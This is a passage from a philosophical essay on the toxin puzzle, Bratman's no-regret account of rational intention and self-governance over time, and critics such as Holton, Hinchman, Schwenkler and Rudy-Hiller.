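At midnight the agent can foresee that she will prefer not to drink the toxin the next afternoon, and that looking back she will endorse that preference. She therefore expects that it will be rational not to drink, so by the linking principle she can't rationally settle on drinking. The scanner detects no intention to drink, and she doesn't get the money. Ann, by contrast, can foresee that it will be rational to refuse the beer, so she can settle on refusing it.

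Holton separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether you can intend to drink the toxin, whether it is rational to intend to drink it, and whether it is rational to drink it. Bratman's answer to the third determines his answer to the second. The first depends partly on psychology. A confused person who fails to think ahead might form the intention and get paid. The linking principle implies only that a rational agent who sees her situation clearly would not form the intention.

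Alberts mistakenly takes Bratman to hold that an ideally rational agent should form the intention, collect the money and then decide not to drink. The linking principle, which Alberts himself sets out, rules out forming an intention that one already expects to abandon rationally. Hinchman also reads Bratman as denying that the agent can form the intention, both in the essay on plan's end and in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010). Alberts then objects that nobody can intend to do what she knows she won't do, so Bratman must be using "intention" in a peculiar sense. The objection doesn't apply to Bratman's view, because he doesn't think a rational agent would have the intention.

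The mistake is understandable, because the no-regret argument is about what to do at the time of action, and it applies to the toxin agent only if we imagine that she has already formed the intention. Bratman himself imagines this in a 2017 essay, where he describes someone who decides to drink the toxin, gets the reward and then has to choose whether to drink it. He isn't conceding that the decision was rational. The same essay retains a norm, close to the linking principle, that someone who plans rationally supposes it will be rationally permissible to carry out her plan when the time comes.

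Holton raises a more serious difficulty by distinguishing two versions of the linking principle. The weak version forbids forming an intention that you believe you *should* reconsider and revise when the time comes. The strong version forbids forming one that you believe you should revise *if* you were to reconsider it, even if you shouldn't reconsider it. Holton rejects the strong version with an example. You are defending a ship against an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. You could calculate the exact position and fire a single missile, but you expect further attacks that will need your attention, so you decide to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If you reconsidered then, you might well find a response that used fewer missiles. Forming the intention and not reconsidering it is still sensible, because firing the extra missiles saves you time.

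Bratman's wording is closer to the weak version, since it concerns an intention that the agent should abandon. To fault the toxin agent, he therefore has to show not only that she would change her mind if she thought again, but also that she should think again. His restricted theory of 1992 implies that she should, since it requires an agent to reconsider when she would obviously do better to drop her plan. The ship's captain is sensible not to reconsider because he needs his attention elsewhere, whereas the toxin agent could spare herself a day of illness with a moment's thought.

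Holton doubts that it would be irrational to intend to drink. He suggests that people may be made in such a way that they can't form the intention, but that this doesn't show that forming it would be irrational. He asks how we would bring up children in a world with many toxin cases, and compares this with teaching them not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise. We would probably train such children to drink. But this is again McClennen's point about useful habits, and the comparison with promising is weaker than it looks. Someone who breaks a promise usually lets down someone relying on her, whereas the billionaire doesn't care whether anyone drinks.

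### What remains of the standard view

The no-regret condition makes an exception to the standard view. Bratman sets out the structure more clearly in his 2005 paper, using a case about wine with dinner. A prior plan creates a presumption in favour of carrying it out, which puts the burden of proof on an agent who wants to abandon it. The presumption is not an extra reason for acting, so it does not revive the problem of bootstrapping. Normally the agent meets the burden if she now ranks some alternative strictly higher, and keeping to the plan anyway would be what Bratman calls "policy worship", after Smart's "rule worship". But if she knows that she would regret acting on her present ranking and would be glad to have kept to her plan, that ranking can fail to defeat the presumption.

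This also explains why Bratman's account of habits was not enough. A habit of not reconsidering might get Ann through dinner without her asking whether to have another beer. Bratman wants to know what she should do if she does ask, and he acknowledges it is unclear how to extend the theory of reasonable non-reconsideration to that case.

The toxin agent's present ranking keeps its ordinary authority because nothing she expects to feel later counts against it. Ann's would too if her taste for a second beer lasted all evening and she expected never to regret giving up the book. The ranking she will have afterwards defeats the one she has at dinner. But the later ranking is only another ranking, and one she doesn't have yet, so at dinner Ann could reasonably ask why she should defer to it.

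## Why later regret should matter: Bratman's revised account and its critics

At dinner, Ann asks why she should defer to a ranking she doesn't have yet. If she defers only because people who heed expected regret usually do better, she is open to the charge of rule worship. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman accepts that the practical benefits of being a planning agent do not fully explain why planning norms have force in a particular case.

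Ann could instead treat her other judgments as evidence against her present one. She favoured the book before dinner and will favour it again afterwards, so perhaps she is mistaken now. Bratman considers and rejects this reasoning in his 2017 essay on self-governance. At dinner Ann thinks her earlier and later judgments are mistaken, and it isn't clear why she should want her judgments to agree over time for its own sake. The reasoning would also be the same if she had never resolved to stop at one beer, and Bratman wants to know what difference the resolution makes.

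Bratman's own answer is that Ann cares about governing her life over time and would fail to do so if she gave in. To defend this answer, he has to explain what governing oneself over time is and why it involves keeping to plans.

### Acting together with oneself

On Bratman's view, a person governs herself at a given moment when her practical standpoint guides what she thinks and does. Her standpoint consists of the values, plans and policies that determine where she stands on a practical question, and it has to be coherent enough to settle it. Diachronic self-governance, or governing oneself over time, requires this at each relevant moment. Ulysses manages his conduct by having himself tied to the mast, but he doesn't govern himself while the sirens sing, because the ropes control what he does and his standpoint doesn't.

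Bratman thinks governing oneself over time takes more than governing oneself at each moment. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. Suppose the man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. He sees value in both options and thinks the two values can't be compared, so he governs himself each time he decides. But Bratman thinks he falls short of governing himself over time, because he has broken the connection by which a planner's earlier intention persists, shapes later thinking and leads to action.

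Bratman supports this claim with a partial parallel between one person's acts over time and several people's acts together. Suppose two people paint a house together. On his theory of shared agency, each intends that they paint it, partly through the other's intention. Each also intends to respond to the other and to fit their detailed plans together. They rightly believe that each one's intention depends on the other's, they expect to succeed if both intentions persist, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

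He finds similar connections in someone who decides in advance how to answer certain questions at an evening interview. When she decides, she intends to act on her decision through the intention she will still have that evening. That evening, she intends to follow through on the decision and to fit the remaining details to those she has already worked out. The parallel is only partial, because her earlier self can influence her later self but not the reverse. Bratman points out, though, that the same is true of generations who build a cathedral. He doesn't think she is literally several agents. He also rejects McClennen's suggestion that a person's earlier and later selves strike a bargain, because the earlier self will no longer be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

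In *Guard against temptation*, Gold also uses the comparison with groups, but she explains willpower as a person's team reasoning with herself over time. On her account, either resisting temptation or giving in can be instrumentally rational.

### An end that can shift the agent's standpoint

Ann's case now poses a problem for Bratman. If she refuses the second beer, she acts against her present evaluation, so she doesn't seem to be governing herself at dinner. If she drinks it, she breaks the connection with her plan. Either way, she doesn't clearly govern herself over time, although people ordinarily regard willpower as a prime example of such self-governance.

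Bratman's solution is to add an end to Ann's standpoint, something she cares about for its own sake. He settles on diachronic self-governance itself, which he thinks is worth wanting. Howard Sobel had suggested that an agent might simply value steadfastness. That could give her enough reason to refuse, but Bratman worries that it amounts to a liking for a tidy mind. He also considers Thomas Kelly's idea that people can sensibly want their past efforts not to have been in vain, but Ann has made no costly efforts, only a decision before dinner.

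This end is conditional. It does not call for as much self-governance as possible, which would count against taking a nap. It applies only when an agent is carrying out a plan over time and her standpoint, including the support this very end would give, would favour continuing. In Ann's case it works as follows:

1. After the first beer, she ranks a second above her book.
2. Refusing would continue her plan, so the end would lend support to refusing if it applied.
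3. If she cares enough about governing herself over time, her standpoint with that support included would favour refusing.
4. Refusing would then fit both her plan and where she stands now, so the condition is met and the end applies.
5. She can now revise her evaluation and favour stopping at one beer.

Bratman doesn't put numbers on this, but the earlier illustrative values show that Ann could either stop or have the second beer. At dinner the beer was worth 8 to her and stopping was worth 6. If self-governance over time adds 3 to the value of stopping, she stops, but if it adds only 1, she has the beer. Bratman accepts that either outcome is possible, and concludes only that willpower sometimes fits with self-governance.

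Ann's later ranking therefore gives her a reason to refuse the beer because of something she already cares about at dinner, which is a better answer to her question than telling her to obey a future self. But this answer gives an agent who doesn't care about governing herself over time no reason to refuse. Bratman argues that temptation and procrastination are so common that this end plausibly has a central place in a planning agent's self-governance. That explains why it is good to have the end, but someone without it could agree and still order the beer. *On self-governance over time* (2021) grants Bratman that self-governance at a moment helps to ground principles of rationality such as means-end coherence, but raises doubts about whether any notion of self-governance over time can play a similar role.

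### Could the same end favour drinking the toxin?

Bratman raises this problem himself. Suppose someone has decided at t1 to drink the toxin, receives the money at t2, and at t3 has the vial in front of her. Drinking would continue her plan, just as refusing the beer continues Ann's. If she cares enough about governing herself over time, her standpoint might shift in favour of drinking. Bratman thinks this must be wrong. He can't say that her wish to stay well will always outweigh that end, because he has allowed the same end to outweigh a wish for more alcohol. He sees no principled reason to treat the two wishes differently.

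His solution is to add a later time, t4, when the agent looks back on her decision at t3 in light of what she then believed about the facts. If she drank, she will regret it. Drinking would connect her with the self who made the decision at t1, but not with the self who looks back at t4. Ann's refusal connects her with both. Bratman includes t4 because he thinks the plan for getting the money already covers it, just as a plan to resist temptation covers the time of looking back. The end therefore does not support drinking, and the rest of the agent's standpoint is against it.

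The parallel with shared agency doesn't establish that t4 matters. Bratman's conditions for acting together don't rule out later regret, so two people can paint a house together even if one of them wishes the following week that she had stayed at home. Later generations of cathedral builders still have work to do, whereas by t4 nothing is left of the toxin plan to carry out. The later self is more like a critic than a partner, and Bratman needs a further reason why her view should count.

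It is also doubtful that the toxin agent's plan extends to t4. Ann's plan includes reading after dinner, so it covers the time when she will be glad or sorry. The toxin agent's plan achieves its purpose at t2, and by t3 she only has to drink. She may never have planned to think about the matter again. Bratman concedes that if she drinks, her intentions from t1 to t3 have all the connections that his parallel requires, so his verdict depends on extending the plan to t4.

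Even if t4 counts, Bratman has to assume that the toxin agent will feel regret then. Suppose that she values governing herself over time at 15 and the illness at −10. If drinking is part of governing herself over time, she will look back on a gain that outweighs the illness and have no regrets, which confirms that drinking was part of it. If it isn't, she will look back on a day's illness that gained her nothing and regret it, which confirms that drinking wasn't part of it. Each assessment is self-consistent. Bratman could choose between them by asking how an agent would look back if she set aside self-governance as an end. Ann would still be glad of her book, and the toxin agent would still be sorry that she drank. This seems the right repair, but it means that the original no-regret condition separates the two cases. The appeal to self-governance gives Ann a reason to care about her earlier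 plan, but it does not independently explain why the toxin agent should abandon hers.

### The cult and the loving week

Hinchman argues that expected regret can't separate the cases either. He imagines someone about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. The man still loves them, so he plans to spend a week showing them how much. He knows that once he joins the cult he will regret the visit and go on regretting it. As the week approaches, he may be tempted to call it off, since it would be simpler to start acting as if he already hated them. By Bratman's test, this looks like a toxin case, because the man expects to regret following through. Hinchman thinks that it is plainly a case of temptation, and that the man can form the intention and rationally stick to it.

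Bratman requires the agent to look back in light of his earlier non-evaluative beliefs, but this excludes only regret that comes from learning new facts. The cult member regrets the visit because his values have changed, even though he can remember exactly what he believed about it and his parents. Bratman could disregard all regret that depends on changed values, but Hinchman replies that ignoring expected changes in values is sometimes irrational. Someone who expects to see life differently after having children may need to plan with that in mind.

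Bratman could give a better reply. He thinks the plan itself determines when plan's end comes, whereas Hinchman takes plan's end to be the point after which the agent's attitude will no longer change. If the man plans to spend a week with his parents, his plan ends when the week does, before the cult has changed him, and at that point he is glad he went. This would answer a simpler version of the example. In Hinchman's version, though, the man also hopes that the visit will later help his parents see that his hatred is not their fault, so his plan does concern the time after he has joined. Either way, if Bratman says the man's plan ends before the regret begins, he must explain why the toxin plan continues until the regret arrives.

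Some plans have no obvious end. Hinchman reports Holton's objection that a person who intends to stay healthy doesn't envisage a time when she will have finished. The verdict can also depend on when a person looks back. Keinan and Kivetz find in *Repenting Hyperopia* that the more time passes after a choice, the more people regret having resisted temptation, for example by choosing work over pleasure. Someone who turns down every party to study might be glad each following morning and sorry ten years later. Bratman can say that a plan for one evening concerns only that evening, but he can't give that answer for a plan that governs her whole youth.

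Hinchman's remedy changes both the standpoint from which the agent looks back and what she might regret. An agent who forms an intention projects a future that makes sense of it. This need not be the future she expects. The man joining the cult projects a future self who can still appreciate what he owed his parents. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman connects this with storytelling and argues that someone who forms an intention expects a narrative to sweep her later self along. She must not project "trust-regret", which is regret at having trusted her earlier intention enough to act on it. The regret also has to be fair, so a person who expects to grow bitter and blame her younger self for everything, as her parents did, can disregard those reproaches.

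On this account, the toxin agent can't form the intention because she can't make sense of asking her later self to trust it. Looking back, she would wonder what she had been thinking. Hinchman contrasts this with inviting someone else to share an intention to drink. If the billionaire paid for such invitations, she could easily issue one insincerely and collect the money, but nobody can knowingly deceive herself in that way.

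This handles the cult case well but makes it harder to say which projected future should guide the agent. Hinchman describes an addict who has resolved to give up drugs but plans to buy them one more time. The addict projects a future in which he is glad he did, and Hinchman argues that this plan has its own rational stability, so the addict would be irrational to run away merely because he is afraid of his dealer. Hinchman uses the example against Bratman, who explains stability by whether the action is truly the agent's own. But if the addict's projection can stabilize his plan, Ann could also project an evening on which she is glad she had her second beer. Bratman can tell her that this won't happen, but Hinchman allows that the future an agent projects may never arrive, so he needs some other way to show her that she is rationalizing.

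Trust-regret also does not settle the dispute with Gauthier. A follower of Gauthier who drank the toxin could say that she was right to trust herself. To show that she ought to regret that trust, Hinchman would have to show that drinking was a mistake.

### Refusing to reconsider

Holton avoids these questions about regret by locating willpower in the refusal to reopen a decision, before any reconsideration begins. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, recounts Holton's example of Homer, who resolves to go running every day. When the alarm goes off on the first morning, Homer is comfortable in bed and begins to doubt whether he wants to be an early-morning runner. If he thinks it over, he will probably decide to stay in bed, because temptation tends to corrupt judgment. But his resolution combines an intention to run with a further intention not to let the first be deflected, so he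 brushes his doubts aside and gets up.

Holton's account has an advantage over Bratman's because his resolute agent doesn't need to predict her feelings accurately, as long as she doesn't reopen the question. On Bratman's account, Ann can use the no-regret argument only if she still believes at dinner that she will regret a second beer. Schwenkler observes that people who are strongly tempted are often confident that giving in will make them very happy, and that they are sometimes right.

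Bratman agrees that refusing to reconsider is often sensible, but he doesn't think it explains every case of willpower. People often do reconsider a resolution, with no side bet to hold them to it, and still keep it. Once Ann has asked herself whether to have another beer, Holton's advice not to reconsider can't help her. Holton's account also does less than Bratman's to distinguish her from the toxin agent, who could likewise resolve not to reconsider.

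The second intention may also offer little protection. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that it is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. Bruxvoort makes a similar point about accounts that add a second-order desire instead. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that any separate reasons for keeping the resolution will seem insufficient. Homer may question his intention not to think about whether to run just as he may question his intention to run.

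Schwenkler argues that both Bratman and Holton overlook temptations that involve no change of mind. In his example, he decides to finish the next section of a paper before teaching at noon. He then fetches coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, consults a colleague, tidies his bibliography and looks at Twitter. By the time he has to leave, he has added one paragraph and a footnote. He never takes back his decision, and each activity seems compatible with getting the work done. A rule against reconsidering wouldn't help him, and neither would the thought of later regret, because he doesn't see himself as doing anything he will regret.

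Ann's plan is unusually exact, since she can't have a second beer and believe that she stopped at one. If she had resolved only to stay sober enough to read, she could have talked herself into a second beer without giving up her resolution. Schwenkler thinks that more specific rules help, but that no list of rules can anticipate every evasion, so people also need the practical wisdom to recognize what they are doing. His example shows that an agent must notice that she is departing from her plan before she can use the no-regret argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

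### A motive for drinking

Rudy-Hiller approaches the toxin case without relying on later feelings. He asks why an ordinary agent cannot intend to drink the toxin, whereas Bratman asks what it would be rational to intend. Rudy-Hiller argues that nobody can form an intention by deliberating if she believes that, when the time comes, she will have no motive that could explain her doing the act intentionally. A motive can explain an act without justifying it. People ask about the motive for a terrible crime because they want to understand it, even if they think nothing could excuse it. Weak-willed people can likewise form intentions that they know to be unjustified.

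This lets him explain why Mele's Ted, who will swallow the toxin whatever he decides, can win the money. When Ted asks himself why he is drinking intentionally, he can answer that he decided to and has no reason not to. Rudy-Hiller counts this as a motive, even though Ted gains nothing by drinking. Rudy-Hiller thinks ordinary agents know at midnight that they would have no such answer.

Rudy-Hiller presents his account as a complement to Bratman's, and suggests that it partly explains the expected regret, since a person who sees no motive for an act can expect to regret doing it. But he also allows that ordinary people sometimes act from sheer wilfulness, doing something only because they have decided to. A sufficiently stubborn person could then expect, at midnight, that she will drink the toxin for that reason, and his principle would not prevent her from forming the intention. He can reply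 that most people aren't that stubborn, or that, unlike Ted, she has a good reason to change her mind. The first reply makes the impossibility of forming the intention depend on temperament. The second assumes that avoiding a day's illness is a good enough reason to abandon the plan, which Gauthier denies.

He also doubts the linking principle, because Ted rationally forms an intention that it may not be rational to carry out. This doubt seems less damaging given the choice Ted faces in the afternoon. Ted loses nothing by keeping his intention, and Bratman's presumption in favour of a prior plan is enough to make keeping it permissible. The stubborn agent, by contrast, could avoid getting ill by changing her mind.
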